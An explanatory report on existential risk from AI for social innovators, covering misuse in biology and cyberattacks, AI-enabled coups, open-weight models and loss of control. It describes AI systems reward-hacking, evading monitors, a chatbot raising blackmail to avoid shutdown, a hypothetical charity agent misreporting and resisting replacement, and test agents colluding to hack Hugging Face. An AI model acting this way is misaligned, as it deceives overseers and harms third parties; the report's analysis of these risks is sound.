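# Existential risk from AI for social innovators: the threats, how they are explained, and what non-specialists can do

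## What existential risk from AI means and how it became a public subject

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, according to *Existential risk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The term also covers other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, some researchers find extinction from AI plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

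### Existential and catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk threatens harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of major institutions, but recovery is possible. Writers often confuse the term with existential risk. Two difficult cases help to distinguish them.

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause over 800 million deaths, about four times the toll that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give for the Black Death. It would probably be the deadliest event in history, but it would not on its own be an existential catastrophe, because nine in ten people would survive to rebuild. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, includes a pandemic only if the survivors fall back to subsistence and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, concedes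 that anyone who predicts such a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

Drawing the line at recovery can look callous when the death toll is already so large. The usual defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw a bigger difference between the two wars, because killing everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, the future could hold at least ten million billion (10^16) lives.

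Some people reject the premises of that argument. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Greaves notes that extinction is less clearly an enormous loss on "person-affecting" views, where an outcome's badness depends on its being bad for particular people, and on views that put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness. A reader can care about the subject without settling this dispute. The death of everyone now alive is a disaster on most moral views, and Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, think present risks are high enough to affect many people alive today.

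A worldwide dictatorship in which nobody dies would still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined the lives of most future people, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues name a permanent dystopia alongside extinction. But Greaves points out that nobody living under a new world regime could be certain that it would last. A regime that fell after thirty years would never have been an existential catastrophe under a definition based only on the eventual result. She prefers to judge a takeover by its effect on reasonable expectations. It counts if it wipes out most of the value that people could expect the future to hold, even if a lucky revolt later restores that value.

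A milder dictatorship is harder still to classify. Bostrom would count even a regime that kept everyone comfortable but stopped technology from advancing, because he measures the loss against "technological maturity", a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to their possible maximum. Many people would call that outcome disappointing at worst. Beard and colleagues observe that the definition depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and they suggest separating extinction risk from existential risk. This seems right for public explanation, because an audience that hears "existential" will usually think of everyone dying, and a speaker who means permanent tyranny would need to say so.

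### How developers build these systems, and why their goals are hard to see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so another programmer can in principle read the code and work out what it will do, but developers make frontier AI differently.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then set up a neural network, a web of simple calculating units in which each connection has an adjustable strength, or "weight". In the long first phase, called pre-training, the network receives a piece of the data and predicts something, such as the next word in a sentence. An automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.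 Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but makes a poor assistant, so developers refine it in post-training. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people who compare answers or from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many recent systems also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

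An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a computer, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers make one by wrapping a model in extra software that lets it plan, store notes and act. For example, an agent with a payment card can book a flight rather than just describe how to book one, as a chatbot would.

Developers write the procedure that trains an AI system, but they don't write the system's goals. Whatever the system has come to pursue is spread across the enormous collection of numbers that training produces. Researchers still understand these inner workings poorly, so they mostly have to infer goals from behaviour, which can mislead them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and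 went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour during training, so researchers could not tell from the agent's perfect record which goal it had learned. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

Both are small examples of misalignment, a gap between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. "Goal" here describes a pattern in what a system does and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. The larger worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them. Chains of thought give developers a partial view of how a system reached an action. But Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalise bad behaviour, a system can learn to produce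 outputs that evade the monitoring while it continues the behaviour.

AI capabilities have grown quickly, and even accounts from early 2026 understate them. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer ones. By May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one Anthropic model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, though only half the time. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. In mathematics, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best system had scored about 5% in July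 2025. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) claims that the company's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May. These systems still need human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. The systems also fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

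### From a specialist worry to a public one

The idea that AI could threaten humanity is older than the technology. In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, an introduction for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. She also quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. These quotations are weak evidence that the worry is correct, as Qureshi says.

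Existential risk from AI reached general audiences in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. By Qureshi's count, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction or propose a particular law, which helps explain why such different people signed it. Other leading researchers remained firmly opposed to this view. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "preposterous". In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that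 frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explained how superintelligence could wipe out humanity, which the statement had not done. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, followed. Its trailer had drawn 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The same article reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade universities, governments and other elite institutions, but that campaign groups were now paying video creators. ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship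 in California recruited people who had made videos about romance novels or climate change, and required them to devote 60% of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society.

View counts measure reach, but viewers may remain unconvinced. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Part of the campaigners' difficulty is salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think of it. They have also learned how much depends on framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first and in what terms. Drew Spartz, a video creator, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot raised the option of blackmail to avoid shutdown, and it flopped. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder",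 based on a detail deep in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views. The new title drew a larger audience, but this kind of change also distorts the public's picture of the evidence.

In 2026 warnings also came from inside AI companies, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems that summer. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators within AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Later that month the Associated Press reported on a briefing that both chief executives gave to the United Nations Security Council.

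These people know the systems better than almost anyone outside the companies. They also have a commercial interest in selling their products and slowing down rivals, and political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI had already accused safety campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Criticism from a departing employee is harder to explain by commercial motive, though one resignation shows little beyond what one person believes.

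### Three ways to divide the threats

Three introductions to AI risk list the threats differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, sort them by cause. Malicious use is intentional, organisational risks are accidental, an AI race comes from the competitive environment, and "rogue AIs" come from the nature of the systems. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and include harms well short of catastrophe, such as scams and lost jobs. Qureshi starts from a scenario in which AI quickly replaces human labour and lists five challenges that could follow.

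| Threat | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Qureshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI for attacks | Malicious use | Malicious use | Easier access to dangerous weapons |
| A small group seizes power | Malicious use | No category of its own | Unprecedented power for small groups |
| AI systems act against human intentions | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions: loss of control | Agents with goals of their own |
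| Accidents and unreliable systems | Organisational risks | Malfunctions: reliability | Not on the list |
| Competition between companies or states | AI race | An obstacle to managing risk | Partly, under conflict and unrest |
| People lose work, skills or influence | AI race | Systemic risks | In the background scenario |
| Mistreatment of AI systems that may have welfare | Not a category | Not a category | A new population of beings |

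The attack row matches best. Misuse, the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, appears in all three because explaining it requires no new theory of how machines behave. Competition is the hardest to place. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a separate threat, while Bengio and colleagues discuss it as a pressure that leads companies to take less care over every other threat. Treating it as a pressure is arguably more accurate, since a race harms nobody until someone releases something unsafe. But listing it separately is useful in practice because it draws attention to treaties and regulation, which a list of technical failures would leave out.

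Sources also differ on where to place gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss growing dependence on AI under the heading of the AI race. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "passive" loss of control from the active kind and discuss it briefly in a chapter on human autonomy, which mostly covers present effects. One study cited there found that after some months of working with AI support, clinicians detected about 6% fewer tumours when working without it. Such a finding is far from evidence that human influence will end, even though the chapter covers both subjects.

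### Social innovators and what their sector has written

A social innovator starts or runs ventures, charities, campaigns or programmes meant to solve a social problem. Organisations such as Ashoka and the Schwab Foundation find and support these people, and a small press serves them. In a few examples of its writing on AI, this press consistently emphasises using the technology, and using it fairly.

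Hala Hanna and Daniel Nowack, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, want more social innovators to have access to AI. They complain that less than 1% of the $290 billion or more in venture capital that went into AI between 2019 and 2024 reached projects with a social purpose. Their examples include LifeBank, a Nigerian company that uses AI to route blood and oxygen to hospitals. The dangers they discuss are biased data, high entry costs, missing skills and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. They do not mention extinction or loss of control.

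Ashoka's *Social Entrepreneurs Leveraging and Shaping Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that introduces a journal issue, presents social entrepreneurs as an early warning system for technology's unintended consequences and as people who should help shape AI as well as adopt it. It does not mention extinction. Gauci is more cautious in *Why social entrepreneurs must lead the way through the AI moral maze*, a 2024 opinion piece that asks whether social enterprises have embraced AI too readily. He names threats to vulnerable people's livelihoods and to the planet, and then dangers "that we can't yet foresee", which could include catastrophe, though he does not name it.

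Three pieces are too few to establish that the sector has ignored existential risk. They do suggest that a social innovator has probably read about AI as an opportunity with side effects, where the main danger is falling behind or harming the people one serves. In Ashoka's letter, the signatories also argue more broadly that social entrepreneurs will have no chance of significantly shaping AI's future if they stay away. This is true almost by definition, but the letter offers no evidence of their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens because someone acts and what would have happened anyway.

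## People using AI to cause mass harm or seize power

A person who wants to kill a great many people must know how to do it, get the materials and carry out the plan, and the defences that might stop or contain the attack must fail. An attacker who gets stuck at any step fails. AI helps much more with some steps than with others, and the steps it helps with most differ between biological attacks and cyberattacks.

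### Where AI helps an attacker

AI probably has the least effect on intent. Very few people want to commit mass murder, and access to a chatbot doesn't usually give someone a motive. AI could still increase the number of attempts, since some people who would like to cause a disaster never try because they expect to fail.

AI can help people who want to do harm most by giving them knowledge. A search engine finds documents, but a model can also explain them, answer follow-up questions and look for mistakes in a plan. Researchers call this extra help "uplift" and measure it against what the same person could have done with the internet alone.

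AI does little to help a biological attacker get materials. A model can't manufacture a controlled substance or unlock a laboratory, and someone still has to order the materials, pay for them and take delivery, which gives other people several chances to notice. A cyberattacker needs only a computer, some money and a connection to the target, so the difficulty of getting materials protects hardly anyone from cyberattacks.

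The two kinds of attack differ even more in execution. Laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which people learn badly from text, whereas an AI agent can carry out a computer attack itself. At the last step AI helps both sides, since a system that finds security flaws for an attacker also finds them for the owner who wants to fix them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose 1,000 people seriously want to carry out a mass attack over a decade, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of the four steps after intent. Multiplying the four chances gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the expected number of attacks is 0.1 per decade. If AI solves the knowledge problem for everyone, only three steps remain. Each person's chance of success rises to 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of attacks rises to one per decade.

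| Invented scenario | Chance of success per person | Expected attacks per decade | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| AI removes the knowledge barrier | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| The same, and better defences stop half of the attacks that would succeed | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | about 39% |
| The same, and better defences stop nine in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |

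The expected number of attacks rises tenfold however many would-be attackers there are. Defences must stop nine in ten of the attacks that would now succeed to bring the number back to its original level. But AI that helps only with knowledge can't raise the number more than tenfold in this example, because the other barriers remain. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with one step or several.

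The calculation wrongly treats the chances of success at each step as independent, when a person who is good at one step is probably good at the others. It also counts every attack as equal, although the danger to humanity as a whole comes from the rare worst case. A stockpile of vaccines might not prevent any attacks but could still save most of the people an attack would have killed.

### The evidence in biology

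*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test of knowledge and execution. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a working laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants were taught no biology and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

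Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the participants and how much the models would help.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and the AI group got further through almost every stage. In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Even 2.6 is well below the tenfold increase in the invented example. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that laboratory skill is easier to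 learn by watching.

This is reassuring evidence about a particular group of people using models that are now old. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who could catch the mistakes that the models often made. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test how hard these are to obtain. So few people finished that the researchers estimated they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

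For newer models, the public has to rely more on developers' own judgements, which outsiders can't check as they can a published trial. In its June 2026 system card (a safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded group with trained staff is a very different user from an undergraduate working alone.

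### The evidence in computer attacks

Evidence about computer attacks is stronger, because testers can let a model attempt the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version soon succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before. No one was defending either network, so AISI could conclude only that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems.

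AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

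Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several substantial caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both views can be right, because the network was easier to attack than a closely watched real one, but the models might have done better with a bigger budget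 or a human guide.

In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

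A company may benefit from advertising how powerful its product is, though this rating came with delays to development and release. Outside test results are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports results from testing the model against real, current software. Astra's success rate on easy challenges was 63%, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed most medium challenges, with a success rate of 30%, up from Sol's 15%. The "Critical" rating describes what a model can do in tests, not how many people will use it for attacks or how much damage they would cause.

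Criminals already use weaker systems. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects to almost any AI model and automates much of the work of breaking into computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and the FBI thinks people with minimal expertise can use the tool. This is the clearest evidence from outside a laboratory that AI has lowered the barriers of knowledge and execution.

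Stealing personal data is a long way from causing mass death. Large outages hit American banks and air travel around the time of the FBI's warning, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting them to the tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts sceptics' argument that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model about as capable as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against longer-term worries, since OpenAI releases its models with safeguards, which may partly explain the calm launch. To cause deaths on a catastrophic scale, an attacker would have to disable something like power or hospitals across a wide area and keep them down while people tried to restore them, which none of these tests measured.

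### How a small group could take power

Unlike a would-be mass murderer, a would-be dictator needs other people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out decisions, and workers must keep the country running. Any of them can refuse, and coups and dictatorships have collapsed when enough of them did.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, thinks advanced AI could remove this check (interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left to refuse. The leader of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass every inspection, then act for the leader once an army or a ministry depends on them. Or a few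 people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development until no rival could stop them.

In the third route, a small team with exclusive access to AI equivalent to a million skilled workers could out-plan a government ministry long before machines replaced any soldiers. A regime that took power this way might also last unusually long, because the people whose refusal to cooperate ended earlier dictatorships would no longer matter much. If it lasted long enough, the coup could become an existential catastrophe.

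This argument is about systems that nobody has built yet, and no laboratory trial has tested it. Replacing an army would take huge numbers of machines as well as clever software, and armed forces change slowly and in public view. Opponents would also have AI, and a parliament or rival agency with systems nearly as good could expose a plot. The argument therefore depends on one group having a large lead. A lead of a few months might be enough if AI development speeds up greatly, but nobody knows whether it will.

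Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as a good officer would. This would help against a president who buys AI from an independent company, but much less against the people who control the training. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties. Such audits are difficult because researchers mostly have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

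The plotters might also lose the power they had seized. A participant in the online discussion of the paper argued that they would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves. This risk might deter sensible plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead, leaving everyone else to face AI systems acting without anyone's instructions, which the next section covers.

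### Limiting access and strengthening defences

Companies try to stop misuse by training models to refuse, monitoring accounts and reserving the most dangerous abilities for approved users. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This calculation illustrates why a company can't rely on refusals alone. It doesn't estimate the real success rate, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also adds further filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

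Restricting access also creates a problem for anyone worried about coups. Davidson and his colleagues want several independent institutions to have the most capable systems, so that no one group gets a decisive lead. But keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals tends to mean limiting access to a short list of users, and someone has to choose who is on it. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who described the government taking over decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Nothing in the report suggests a plot, but it illustrates how a reasonable safety measure can concentrate power, and why courts or legislatures might want to oversee the list.

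Screening DNA orders makes it harder for an attacker to get the materials they need. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works the same way whichever AI model the attacker used, if any. Its weakness is that some suppliers don't screen, and an attacker will look for one of them.

The NCSC's advice on computer attacks is mostly familiar: fix known flaws within hours, watch for intruders, take old systems offline and keep tested backups. Small organisations have a particular reason to follow it, because the FBI found ARTEX especially good at breaking into neglected systems, such as partner and supplier websites, and moving from there into larger organisations. Even a charity with little worth stealing may have a login to the systems of a hospital or city government.

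### The dispute over open models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers lose control once they publish, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can train its refusals away. ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, shows the same problem on a small scale. Its author took it down in October, but copies kept spreading, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. The most common models on the attackers' machines that the FBI analysed came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers chose these models for their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards.

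The case for openness is also strong. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use as Chinese ones, and that companies can adapt an open model to their own data and run it on their own machines. A charity that handles confidential records may value that just as much. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep powerful AI to itself, and it lets independent researchers examine models that a company would otherwise keep private. People who most fear a coup may therefore want a model published when people who most fear a homemade pandemic want it withheld.

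Much of the political argument about open-weight models concerns issues other than misuse. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models that is mostly about American dependence on China. The committees' chairmen want to ban these models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren finds the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since hidden flaws are possible in any AI system. Such a ban would do almost nothing about misuse, because a criminal could still download the models.

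The gap between open models and the best closed ones matters more for misuse. A summary on AISI's website says recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months measured through most of 2025. AISI doesn't claim the gap will stay this small after the latest jumps in ability. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open models could match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. If they do, restricting access to Astra mainly gives defenders some months to repair their systems before attackers can run something similar without restrictions.

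## AI systems that escape human control

The argument about loss of control is that people could end up unable to correct or stop the AI systems they built even if everyone involved means well, whereas misuse requires someone who wants to do harm.

### The argument and where it might fail

1. Developers build AI agents that are more capable than people at most of the work that brings money and power.
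2. Training gives some of these agents goals that differ from those their developers intended.
3. Keeping resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so the agents tend to do both.
4. The agents behave well while people are watching, so tests don't reveal the problem.
5. People notice too late, or can't act on what they notice.

The conclusion needs all five claims, so anyone who doubts it can ask which one fails.

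Progress might stop before anyone builds such agents. Today's systems do best at tasks with a clear right answer, and most of the work of running a company or an army doesn't have one. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but the argument doesn't depend on a date, and companies are trying to build these agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can advance AI research. Developers could remove much of the danger by selling narrow tools instead, but customers will pay more for an agent that does the whole job.

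People use AI assistants every day and mostly get what they asked for, which also counts against the claim about goals. Training seems to get the goals roughly right, and a company would soon lose customers if its product disobeyed them. But training and markets only correct faults that somebody notices. A goal can look right in every situation that developers try and turn out wrong in the next one, as with the video-game agent and its coin, and agents with more freedom will meet more new situations.

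An AI agent could have a reason to avoid being shut down even though nobody has given it the fear of death that evolution gave people. If it has to finish a project by Friday, it can't do so if someone turns it off on Wednesday, and extra money or computing power would probably help. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence", because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. One objection is that this logic applies fully only to an agent that pursues one result at any cost. Trained models also have habits, such as stopping when told, and most ambitious people don't try to seize the world's resources. This objection seems right about present systems, but it becomes less reassuring as developers train agents to work for days without giving up. The comparison with ambitious people is also limited, since they are moderate partly because others can stop them.

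Developers can penalise only the bad behaviour they detect, so training favours agents that don't get caught as well as agents that behave well. Some models have already learned to evade monitoring in this way. Behaving well only under observation seems to require an agent that recognises tests, keeps a long-term plan and leaves no sign of it in its written reasoning, but training can produce a similar result without all of these abilities.

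A final objection is that people can turn computers off, and that a system with bad goals would probably make clumsy mistakes first. This objection is strong while the system is easy to replace, but weaker if a hospital or a bank can't function without it, because whoever orders the shutdown must be sure enough of the danger to accept the disruption. Other copies may also still be running elsewhere.

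### An agent that finds people jobs

Suppose an employment charity uses an AI agent to match its clients with jobs. The agent can read client files, write to employers and update the charity's records. The funder pays for each placement, so the company that supplies the agent keeps training it to record more placements. Before the charity used the agent, staff recorded 40 placements a month, and 30 of the 40 people placed were still in work three months later.

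Some vacancies are for a single day in a warehouse. They are easy to fill and each one counts as a placement, so the training favours them. After six months the agent records 200 placements a month, many of them for the same people. The charity's headline figure has risen fivefold, but only 10 placements a month lead to a job that lasts three months, two thirds fewer than before.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. People do this too, for example under payment-by-results contracts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known AI example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

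The charity can fix the problem as long as its staff can check the agent's work. If a caseworker rings a few clients and hears about the one-day jobs, the charity can start counting only people still employed after three months. The agent might then learn to mark everyone who doesn't answer the phone as employed, and staff would have to fix that too. These failures waste time and let down some clients, but the charity remains in control.

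Now suppose the agent is better than the staff at every part of the job, and the charity also has it handle the follow-up calls, the reports to trustees and all dealings with employers. It could persuade employers to keep clients on the payroll for three months with almost no hours. It could work out which files the auditors usually check and find good jobs for those clients only. Staff would read convincing reports of excellent results and have no other source of information. If the director considered replacing the agent, it would have a reason to advise her against it, since a new system might record fewer placements. She would also need the agent's figures to make the decision.

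This can happen without the agent disliking anyone. The charity's failure isn't a catastrophe, because the agent controls very little. A similar failure would be catastrophic only if such systems ran things like armies, power grids or the development of new AI, and the people responsible for them were as helpless as the director. This invented example shows how the parts of the argument fit together, but only evidence from real systems can show whether agents behave this way.

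### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why, and they report on this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood Research are both AI safety organisations.

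Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way. On 8 July an agent stuck on one left a request for help in a software store that other agents also used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and made rules about who could veto a plan. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

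The agents apparently wanted data held by Hugging Face because they hoped it would show them how an automated scorer worked. They had found a way to work out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. In fact, the scorer did not check their methods, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

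The later investigation found from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. This contradicts an early account by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Some agents refused to take part, and those that joined in did so because they thought it would help the other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

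Others gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the group could learn from what happened to them. This fits better with the claim that survival matters to an AI agent only as far as it helps with a goal than with the idea that agents have a fixed drive to survive, especially as some of these agents thought they had already failed.

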